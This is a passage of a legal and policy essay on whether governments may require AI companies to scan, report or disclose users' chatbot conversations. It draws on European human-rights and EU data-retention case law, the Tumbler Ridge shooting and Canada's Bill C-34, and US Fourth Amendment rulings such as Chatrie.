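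In 2020, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) took the same view of a French law that required telecoms companies to analyse their customers' data automatically for signs of terrorism. The court held that the analysis interfered with privacy whatever happened to the data afterwards, and was likely to deter people from speaking freely.

A law might instead order AI companies to take "reasonable steps" against misuse, without mentioning scanning. If companies could realistically comply only by scanning, a court should attribute the scanning to the state. In *Podchasov*, the judges looked beyond the wording of the Russian law to what the company would have to do in practice.

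### Roman Zakharov and direct access

Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a Russian publishing company, complained that phone companies had to install equipment that let the security services listen to any mobile call. Russian law required officers to get a judge's permission for each interception, but they did not have to show it to the phone company. The rules also prohibited the equipment from logging their interceptions, so a supervisor had no way to discover one that no judge had approved.

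In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's system for intercepting phone calls violated the right to privacy. Russian judges often approved interception requests without supporting evidence. Some authorised the interception of every phone call in an area where a crime had taken place. The law also allowed interception for offences as minor as pickpocketing.

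The court requires more when a state targets individuals. As well as setting the usual limits on scope, duration and use of the data, the law must define the kinds of offence that justify interception. Whoever authorises the surveillance must be able to check that a specific person is reasonably suspected, and the authorisation must identify that person or a single set of premises. The court also held that Russia could not justify automatically keeping clearly irrelevant material for six months.

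An AI company that gave the police a login to its chat archive would recreate the Russian system. Under a safer system, an officer would send the company a court order, and an employee would check the order and release only the conversations it covers. The police and the company should both keep a record.

In Zakharov's case, the court also said that the public should have access to rules that affect people's privacy. Russia had published its equipment rules only in a ministry magazine for communications specialists. So a government could not easily justify a secret technical standard for what AI companies' classifiers must detect. It could probably withhold the exact trigger phrases, because publishing them would help people evade the software.

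### The safeguards in Big Brother Watch

If the *Zakharov* rules applied to every kind of surveillance, a state could never scan everyone's chats, because it has reason to suspect almost none of the users. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Big Brother Watch* that bulk interception needs different rules. It reasoned that agencies use bulk interception mainly to discover unknown threats, so requiring reasonable suspicion makes less sense. The judges gave the example of cyberattacks, which they thought a state can detect only by looking at digital traffic.

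In exchange, the court required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks from the first authorisation to a review after the operation. The right-hand column below lists ways a legislature could adapt them to AI.

| Stage | What the court requires | Equivalent for AI scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Approval by a body independent of the government, which knows the purpose and the categories of search terms | An independent commission approves each type of danger the classifier looks for |
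| Searches for a known person | Recorded reasons and separate internal approval beforehand | The same, before anyone searches for a particular user |
| Operation | Independent supervision, with detailed records of every stage | A regulator inspects the logs and measures the classifier's errors |
| Storage and sharing | Clear limits on how long officials keep material, and safeguards when they send it abroad | Deletion of harmless chats, and no unrestricted transfers to foreign agencies |
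| Later review | An independent body that can order officials to stop and to destroy data | Users can complain without proving that the software flagged them |

The authorising body does not have to be a court, but it cannot be a minister. Britain failed this test because a minister issued the warrants. The warrant applications also did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a known person without anyone else's prior approval. The certificates describing what analysts could read were so vague that one category was simply intelligence on terrorism.

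The court also found that Britain had violated journalists' freedom of expression, because the law did not require a judge or similar body to approve searches aimed at their confidential material. A reporter who tests whether a chatbot gives advice on nerve agents would probably set off a weapons classifier. Under this ruling, officials who realised they were reading confidential journalistic material would need independent approval to continue.

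*Big Brother Watch* gives less support than it first appears to for a government that wants to scan chats. The court approved bulk interception as a defence against "serious external threats", and noted that agencies generally aim it at communications that cross borders. Police can get a warrant against someone inside the country, and the judges acknowledged that a state may have less intrusive ways to obtain such a person's messages. A national scanning law would apply mostly to people whom police could reach with an ordinary warrant. It would also cover every conversation, whereas British agencies had to choose the cables most likely to carry useful foreign messages.

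### Podchasov and encryption for everyone

In July 2017, Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users whose phone numbers it linked to suspected terrorists. All six had turned on "secret chats", which only the sender and recipient can read. Telegram replied that it could not open these chats without weakening encryption for all its users. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

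Anton Podchasov, an ordinary Telegram user, challenged the order with 34 other people. Russia told the European Court of Human Rights that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg in April 2017 and another that the authorities prevented that December. The judges accepted that encryption can make investigations harder, but they found the duty to decrypt disproportionate because weakening encryption would expose people who threatened nobody, and criminals could exploit the weakness too. They cited calls for other methods. One group that intervened in the case had suggested searching seized devices or using flaws in a suspect's software.

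The judgment protects most chatbot users less than it protects Telegram users. A model on a company's servers normally has to process the user's words in readable form, so the company can scan them without breaking any encryption. The judgment matters more for AI services that process prompts in a sealed environment the operator cannot inspect. If the state demanded a copy of every suspicious conversation, a company offering such a service might have to remove this protection for all its customers. A milder law could let the company run a classifier inside the sealed environment to block dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone.

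A government could also require scanning on people's own phones and computers, where some AI models run. In a 2022 opinion on a proposed law against child abuse, EU data protection authorities warned that such scanning would probably lead to substantial, untargeted access to unencrypted material. The European Court of Human Rights quoted this opinion in *Podchasov*.

Russia required companies to store the contents of everyone's communications for six months and related data, such as who wrote to whom, for a year. The court said it was "struck" by the breadth of this duty, which covered everyone, everywhere, with no link to any threat. It condemned the duty so strongly that it is hard to see how a European state could impose the same one on AI companies.

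### The EU court's line on stored records

The CJEU's case law began with records about communications, such as phone numbers, times and locations. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep this data for six months to two years. Several countries kept similar laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned Sweden and Britain, the court ruled that a state may not require general retention of this data, even to fight serious crime. But it may require companies to keep data on people or places with an objective link to such crime.

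Governments replied that national security was their own responsibility. The court addressed this argument in October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net*, a group of cases about French and Belgian law. The CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) states that EU law bars a state from ordering general retention, whether to combat crime or to protect national security, except when the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

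A state that relies on this exception must let a court or an independent body review the order and issue a binding decision. The CJEU allows the order to last only as long as strictly necessary, though the state can extend it if the threat persists. The judges added that general retention must not become systematic. A government that feared AI-assisted terrorism would therefore have to prove the threat again at each renewal and could not use the exception to look for fraud.

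The court applied the same limits to the automated analysis in the French law, which is the closest EU precedent for a compulsory classifier. A state may order such analysis only while it faces a threat of this kind. The criteria must be specific and reliable, and they may not rely solely on sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinions. A human must re-examine each match before the state takes any measure against the person concerned.

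These cases mostly involved telecoms companies, but according to JD Supra, the court said that its principles also apply to duties imposed on cloud companies and other online services. It would therefore not make much difference if an AI company argued that its chatbot is a different kind of service.

#### The 2024 ruling on internet addresses

The court became more lenient in 2024 in a case about Hadopi, a French agency that warned people who shared pirated films and music. Hadopi needed the names of people using particular internet addresses, the numbers that identify a connection. In 2020 the court had allowed general retention of these addresses only to fight serious crime or protect security. The CJEU's *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024) permits general retention to fight any crime, on conditions. Companies must keep the addresses in what the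 court called "genuinely watertight" separation from other data, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes this as a partial departure from the court's strict approach. The campaign group that lost the case goes further. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling a major U-turn that lets police identify people automatically, for petty reasons and without prior review by a judge. The objection is reasonable, since film piracy is a long way from terrorism. But the judgment concerns who used a connection and does not permit a state to store or scan what people wrote.

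An EU country could probably require AI companies to log the IP address behind each session, as long as the companies kept the log separate from the chats. That separation would be hard to maintain if police already had a suspicious conversation and wanted to know who wrote it. Judge Ranzoni's objection to the German phone register would then apply too.

### A law to scan every chat for weapons requests

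Suppose a European country required AI companies to run a classifier on every conversation to detect requests for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Their employees would read the flagged conversations and send the serious ones to the authorities. The companies would not have to store the rest.

The government would have a reasonable case at the European Court of Human Rights, because the law has a narrow purpose, the harm it aims to prevent is extreme, and the software would discard almost everything immediately. The court would expect all the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch*, and might still object that the law allowed searches of people inside the country when the police could have used warrants. It would also have to decide whether scanning everyone can ever be strictly necessary, as its rules on secret surveillance require. A law that covered all crime or made companies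 keep every chat would be much more likely to fail.

EU law would be harder to satisfy. The government would have to show a threat to national security that was at least foreseeable. Test results from developers would help show this, particularly alongside intelligence that a group was trying to build a weapon, but even a well-supported order would have to be temporary.

The classifier would also read the content of conversations, which the CJEU protects more strongly than records about them. In 2015 it ruled for Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian who had complained that Facebook sent his data to the United States. The judges held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A scanning law that gave such access could not be justified by its benefits, however large.

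The government would argue that its access is not general because officials see only the flagged chats. Critics would reply that the company examines every chat on the state's orders, and that it makes little difference who owns the computer. The critics are right that the state is responsible for the scan, but that does not mean the scan gives the state access to everything. A court could treat scanning by software that deletes harmless text as a serious interference with privacy that a state can sometimes justify. The CJEU has not settled this question, and neither has the EU's temporary rule on scanning messages for child abuse material, which concerns voluntary scanning by companies.

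### A million false alarms

Whether the scan is necessary depends partly on how many innocent people it would flag. As an invented example, suppose that one billion people use AI services, 1,000 of them are planning an attack, and the classifier flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else.

The classifier finds 990 of the 1,000 plotters. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, or about one million innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, only about one in 1,000 flagged people is a plotter. If there were only 10 plotters, the classifier would find all or nearly all of them and still flag about a million innocent people.

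This calculation assumes that each user has only one chance of setting off a false alarm. If the same error rate applied to each conversation, and each user had 100 conversations a year, about 9.5% of users, or 95 million people, would set off at least one false alarm a year. The true figure would be lower if the same users, such as crime writers and microbiologists, repeatedly set off false alarms.

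A government can reduce the errors by having employees review the alarms or by scanning fewer people. In the table, reviewers confirm 95% of the alarms about plotters and 1% of the alarms about innocent people. The smaller group is one million users of specialised biology tools, including half of the plotters.

| Who is scanned | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
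|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, classifier only | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Everyone, with human review | 941 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Users of biology tools, classifier only | 495 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Users of biology tools, with human review | 470 | 10 | 98% |

Human review is affordable at this scale. If each flagged chat took five minutes to read, about 50 full-time employees could review a million in a year. If police spent 20 hours investigating each one, they would need more than 12,000 officers. In a 2015 resolution quoted in *Podchasov*, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe cited independent American reviews and said that mass surveillance did not appear to have helped prevent terrorist attacks and had diverted resources that might have prevented them.

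Review itself invades privacy, because strangers read the chats of a million innocent people. It may also work less well than the table suggests. The innocent people a classifier flags are those who sound most like plotters, so reviewers are also likely to have trouble telling them apart from real ones. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, some 200,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion. Running a second classifier before anyone reads the chats could spare many users from human review, but only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

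The smaller scan is far more accurate, but it misses over half of the plotters, so a government could argue that it is not a true alternative under the necessity test. With human review, scanning everyone finds 471 more plotters. It also leaves about 10,000 more innocent people under suspicion, and employees read the chats of about 999,000 more innocent people.

If those 471 people could each kill thousands, many judges would accept that tradeoff. The case for scanning everyone depends heavily on how many plotters use the monitored services, and these figures do not rule out that it is sometimes necessary. If there were only 10 plotters, the wider scan would find about five more, and the number of false alarms would barely change.

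A government rarely knows that number in advance. It could begin by scanning only the conversations of people who use the most dangerous tools, have an independent body count how many alarms prove real, and publish the result. The government would have a much better argument for extending the scan if it found plotters whom investigators had missed and if evidence showed that others were using ordinary chatbots. If a year of scanning flagged only innocent users, such as novelists and biology students, it would be difficult to justify extending it to another billion people.

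## Duties to report users to the police

When an employee reads an alarming conversation, American and Canadian law mostly lets the company decide whether to call the police. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 has made that arrangement hard to defend, but a duty to report can send officers to the homes of people who meant no harm.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been discussing scenarios involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it, but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referring a user to the police.

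On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

By November, relatives, survivors, the school district and the provincial government had brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California. British Columbia sued on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's further allegation that employees who read the shooter's chats considered her a credible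 risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders declined. OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public.

On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that the shooter sent more than 10,000 messages and none mentioned the school. If that is right, the police could not have learned from a referral in June 2025 where she would attack.

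The police might still have combined a report from OpenAI with what they already knew. Officers had answered several mental health calls at the home and had seized guns whose lawful owner later petitioned to get them back. A report might have made the police more cautious about the guns, or it might have added little to what they knew. The court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

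On 3 December the judge ordered OpenAI to make the chat logs public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs. The order may make other users uncomfortable, since it means a company's safety records can end up in the newspapers.

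### Canada's response

Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police and said that it had already loosened its criteria for reporting users, which no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported Van Rootselaar.

In March, AI minister Evan Solomon asked OpenAI to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The request was understandable, but it is hard to reconcile with the legality test because no statute set its limits.

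In June, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines would be advisory, so a company would not break the law merely by keeping silent. But it would have to disclose its criteria for contacting the police, if it had any, and how often it had done so.

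The bill also says that companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content. But if a user expresses an intention to kill, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a human crisis service. The chatbot can hardly do that without examining what people type, so the bill requires some automated detection even though it requires no reports. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill in November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

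Eight deaths are far fewer than the 50 in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The shooting still matters for catastrophic misuse because the guidelines would apply to a risk to even one person, so they would also cover a plan to release a pathogen. It also matters because legislators tend to respond to attacks that have happened, and nobody has yet caused mass death with an AI system.

Reporting rules designed to prevent shootings may work poorly for other kinds of attack. Someone building a biological weapon may ask technical questions for months without expressing any anger. Bill C-34 also covers only chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, so it probably wouldn't cover a specialised tool for designing viruses.

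### What companies already report

Anthropic referred a user in Florida to the police in 2026. She had allegedly told its chatbot, Claude, of a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a diary. Software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony.

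The charge concerns what she wrote, and Florida's law applies to threats sent in a way that another person may view. A case about a planned attack would not depend on who could read her messages. Her lawyers could argue that she was writing to a machine and did not expect a person to read it. The prosecution can answer that company employees could read the chat and that one of them did.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The number also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people OpenAI missed. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

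In the CIVICUS Lens interview *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado observes that under such voluntary systems, a company can raise its reporting threshold again, its promises do not bind its competitors, and no independent body can review its decisions.

### Four duties that already exist

Therapists, internet companies and banks have had reporting duties for decades. The rules differ most in how sure the person reporting has to be.

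| Duty | What triggers it | Certainty required | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California psychotherapists | A patient's threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | A serious threat that the patient has communicated | The victim and the police |
| US online providers | Apparent child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of facts that make an offence apparent | A national clearing house, NCMEC |
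| US banks | A transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, that may involve crime or has no apparent lawful purpose | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect | The Treasury's financial crime unit |
| EU hosting services, under article 18 of the Digital Services Act | Information about a past, present or likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Suspicion | Police or judicial authorities in the country concerned |

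The therapists' duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The state's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to the threats described in the table.

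One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the husband of a victim, argues that the same duty applies to OpenAI. The company replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even if a court extended *Tarasoff* to chatbots, the plaintiffs would have to explain how the victims were identifiable if no message mentioned the school. Because the duty depends on identifiable victims, it fits a threat against a named person much better than a plan to infect a city.

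Child abuse reports require less prediction than reports about future attacks, because an image is usually illegal whatever the user plans to do next, and software can match it with a known file. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child abuse reports for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of its police referrals. Reports about future attacks depend far more on interpretation, so the police would find the same volume much harder to use.

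Banks need only a reason to suspect wrongdoing to file a report, and federal law protects them from civil liability for reporting. This encourages them to report doubtful cases, and helps explain the millions of reports that the Cato Institute criticizes.

Article 18 is the closest existing model for AI. It requires a company to inform the authorities promptly once it becomes aware of the information, while article 8 of the same law bans general duties to monitor. But article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A chatbot company stores its users' prompts but also generates the answers, and the EU's courts have not settled whether it counts as a host. If it does, a European counterpart of the OpenAI reviewers would probably have had to report Van Rootselaar, since suspicion of a likely crime is a lower threshold than a credible and imminent plan.

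### Why the United States does not order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and private parties who act as its agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to alcohol and drug tests that railway companies gave their crews. The Court included tests that federal rules allowed but did not require, because the government had actively encouraged them. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for plots, courts would probably treat the companies as state agents. Searches normally require a warrant, and no judge could find grounds for a warrant to search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Defendants could then ask courts to exclude evidence from the searches.

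If the government requires a company to search its users' files, the company may count as a state agent, and prosecutors may lose the evidence it finds. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but expressly not requiring them to look for it. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that this reporting duty did not make AOL a state agent when it chose to scan users' files. Prosecutors can therefore use evidence from searches that companies choose to run.

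*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows that the body receiving a report can also conduct a search in the legal sense. AOL's filter recognised one of four images attached to an email and stopped the message. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental body, or at least a government agent, because of the powers and duties Congress had given it, and that opening the email was a search. If Congress set up a similar centre for AI threats, its staff could face the same objection if they read a user's whole history when the company had examined only one chat.

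A government could still defend some compulsory scanning. The Court upheld the railway tests without warrants because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute anyone. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) it rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and passing the results to the police. By that reasoning, a law requiring companies to detect and block requests for help with weapons would be easier to defend than one that also required them to give users' names to the police.

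A company that must report only what it finds can avoid the duty by not looking. Harsher penalties for failing to report increase the incentive not to look.

### The dispute over compulsory reporting

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have been better than just banning her. But *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may say from rules that make companies monitor what users say. Emails, text messages and stored documents also pass through technology companies, and Geist sees no clear reason why a duty for chatbots wouldn't extend to them. He would instead make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and how many reports they make. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

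Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, is more worried that AI companies cannot know enough about a user to assess a threat. Threat assessors consider a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, whereas an AI company mostly has fragments of text. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab argues that companies facing a legal duty would report ambiguous cases to protect themselves. The police would have to sort through these reports, and people might stop using AI to talk through dark thoughts. He thinks an expert agency between the companies and the police would help, but it would still receive the same fragments of text.

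Diab's point about context is strong when software makes the decision, because almost everyone it flags will be innocent. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, if the employees who read the chats did recommend a referral. Police had much of the missing context but could have used it only if someone had told them about the chats. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar recommendations its staff made in 2025 about people who never hurt anyone, so it is hard to tell whether the warning its managers ignored was rare.

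Niki Sharma, who was British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, argued that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. The Tyee (2026) argues that human review offers little accountability when the reviewers' employer sets the threshold in private. OpenAI considered Van Rootselaar dangerous enough to ban, and the families argue that the people around her therefore had a right to be warned.

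*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published in a University of Minnesota law journal, supports a legal duty to report but proposes that experts screen worrying content before it reaches the police. It concedes that an unexpected police visit can escalate into serious harm, and that a mandatory law might not resolve a case as uncertain as Tumbler Ridge. Geist's proposal is compatible with a narrow reporting duty, because publishing the criteria would also show whether the duty worked.

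### A duty limited to mass-casualty threats

A law could require companies to report a user only when their staff knew of a credible and imminent plan to kill many people. Such a law would have a good chance of passing the proportionality test because it would affect few users and serve a very important aim. If it expressly stated that companies need not search, it would reduce the state agent problem in the United States. In Europe, a specific report could oblige the police to act under *Osman*.

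Such a law might change little, however. OpenAI was already using a test of credible and imminent planning in June 2025, and decided that Van Rootselaar did not meet it. A legal duty would let a regulator or court question that decision, and would bind companies that have no policy, but it would not clearly have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar.

Imminence is also a poor test for biological weapons. A plotter may need months to obtain equipment and grow a pathogen, and by the time an attack is imminent the police may be too late. A better test would require evidence of intent together with a concrete step. It would cover a user who says he wants to kill thousands of people and describes the cultures he has started growing, but not one who only asks how anthrax spreads.

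The penalties matter as much as the definition. If companies faced heavy fines for every missed attack, they would report novelists and students to be safe. A fairer law would punish companies only when they knowingly fail to report, and would protect them if they honestly misjudge a user as dangerous or harmless. Uncertain cases should go to trained assessors, and urgent ones directly to the police. Machado adds that users should know when a company may share their conversations and have a remedy if it flags them wrongly. The company should send only the relevant exchanges, and the police should need a court order for the rest.

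A company could still avoid the duty by not reading any user content. Requiring it to publish whether and how it looks for these threats would reveal that choice without ordering it to search.

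## Government demands for chat records under the US Fourth Amendment

Police who learn of an alarming conversation will usually want to read the rest of that user's chats. They may also ask a company to identify unknown users, such as everyone who asked about a certain pathogen. Whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for either request depends on the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed in June 2026.

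### How the third-party doctrine arose

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them. It reasoned that he had given the information to the banks voluntarily, and so took the risk that they would pass it to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his home phone. If judges applied this doctrine strictly today, police could read almost anything people store with an internet company without needing a warrant.

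The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding by five votes to four that police had needed a warrant to obtain a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies. The Court reasoned that these records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, because people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The suspect had also not really chosen to share the records, since phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow. It covered seven days or more of location data and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

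### The Chatrie decision

In May 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Camera footage and witness accounts suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant covered a radius of 150 metres and went to Google, whose Location History service logged users' positions about every two minutes.

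Google first supplied an hour of anonymous data on 19 users. Police picked nine, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including outside the area. Police then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The warrant gave officers almost no guidance on how to choose users. They had asked for further data on all 19, and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June that obtaining the location data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that the Fourth Amendment makes no exception for short periods. She thought a time limit offered little protection when officers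 could choose the hours they wanted from a database of everyone's past movements.

The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, because Chatrie had turned on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. The majority answered that Google repeatedly urged people to enable the service without explaining how closely it would track them. It added that almost everything on a smartphone requires some choice by the user, and that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

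Justice Samuel Alito dissented and would have applied *Miller*, since Chatrie had chosen an optional service and the police wanted two hours of data centred on a public place. He also complained that the ruling could not help Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves invalid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply.

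The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It told the federal appeals court in Virginia to examine whether probable cause supported each of the three steps and whether each step was specific enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would already have rejected at least the second and third steps, because officers decided whom to investigate further without returning to a judge.

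### Does the ruling protect conversations with AI?

*Chatrie* concerns location data, so it does not settle whether users can reasonably expect their chatbot histories to stay private. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal decision on that question.

Users' best argument comes from Kagan's comparison of Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Saved chats fit easily on that list. They can also reveal more than location data, which may show that someone visited a clinic but not what they feared. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that chats deserve the same protection as letters and emails. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant to read emails stored by a provider.

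Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would protect such records as property. He pointed out that Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history. Someone who can do the same with their chats has a similar claim. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a student note in the California Law Review, also favours a property approach and would treat cloud data as "papers" under the Fourth Amendment.

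The main reason to doubt that the Fourth Amendment protects chat records is that people type their prompts deliberately, whereas a phone logs its owner's movements in the background. An AI company's own system also receives and answers the prompt, unlike an email provider, which carries a message to somebody else. The government could therefore compare the company to Miller's bank, or to a friend who repeats a conversation to the police. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the lead opinion in Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reasoned similarly that people choose to send their searches to Google and could use a library instead. Alito's dissent also places search histories within the third-party doctrine.

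The library argument has been much weaker since *Chatrie*, because the majority refused to make privacy depend on whether people could live without a service. The comparison with a friend also fits poorly when no employee normally reads the chat. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data the more users treat it as their own and the more it reveals about them. On that basis, federal courts will probably protect the text of ordinary private chats, but may not protect account holders' names and payment details, which look more like the records in *Miller*.

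A chatbot's design could affect whether the Fourth Amendment protects users' conversations. Lawyers on a panel reported by Perkins Coie warned that courts might consider how a service collects, stores and shares them. The government has a stronger argument against protection when a company tells users its staff may read their chats than when it keeps the chats encrypted.

### What the Stored Communications Act already requires

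Congress has filled part of the gap by statute. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, police generally need a warrant to get the content of communications, but they can get basic customer details with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both prompts and answers count as content. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as communications, even though a computer is on the other end.

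Federal investigators seem to accept this. Homeland Security agents cited the Act when they sought ChatGPT records in 2025, and the FBI obtained a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn concedes that the Homeland Security agents may have copied the citation from an older application.

However, some interpretations of the Act let police obtain content without a warrant if it is more than 180 days old or the user has already opened it, according to Pell and Salgado (2026) in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. Pell and Salgado would require a warrant for all content. They would also let defendants exclude evidence that police obtained by violating certain provisions, which the Act does not currently allow. If the Fourth Amendment covers chats, police need a warrant even for old or opened ones, and Congress cannot remove that requirement.

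In the meantime, users' privacy also depends on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content, while xAI's policy lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants but doesn't specify which is required for each type of data. OpenAI received 309 government requests of all kinds in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier but still very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Of these, 75 were for content, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts.

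### Asking who typed a prompt

Police usually name the account they want to search. In a reverse search, they describe something a user did and ask the company to identify that user.

In 2025, Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. He had told an undercover agent about his conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The agents obtained a warrant that quoted his prompts and ChatGPT's answers and ordered OpenAI to identify the account. OpenAI complied, and the government arrested a suspect.

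Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant narrow enough because it sought one person, whom the agents already had good reason to suspect, and the long, distinctive answers made a false match very unlikely. Abdalla, reporting on the Global Network Initiative's discussion in November 2026, likewise describes the request as appropriately scoped, but says the method is open to misuse if governments adopt it without safeguards.

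A new kind of warrant can spread quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, so it can no longer answer these warrants. An AI company could also keep fewer chat records, but it would then have less material for detecting misuse itself.

### A search for everyone who asked about a pathogen

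Suppose the FBI asked an AI company with 700 million users for the name of everyone who had asked about anthrax in the past month. If one user in 10,000 had done so, the company would hand over 70,000 names. Most would belong to people such as students, farmers and veterinarians.

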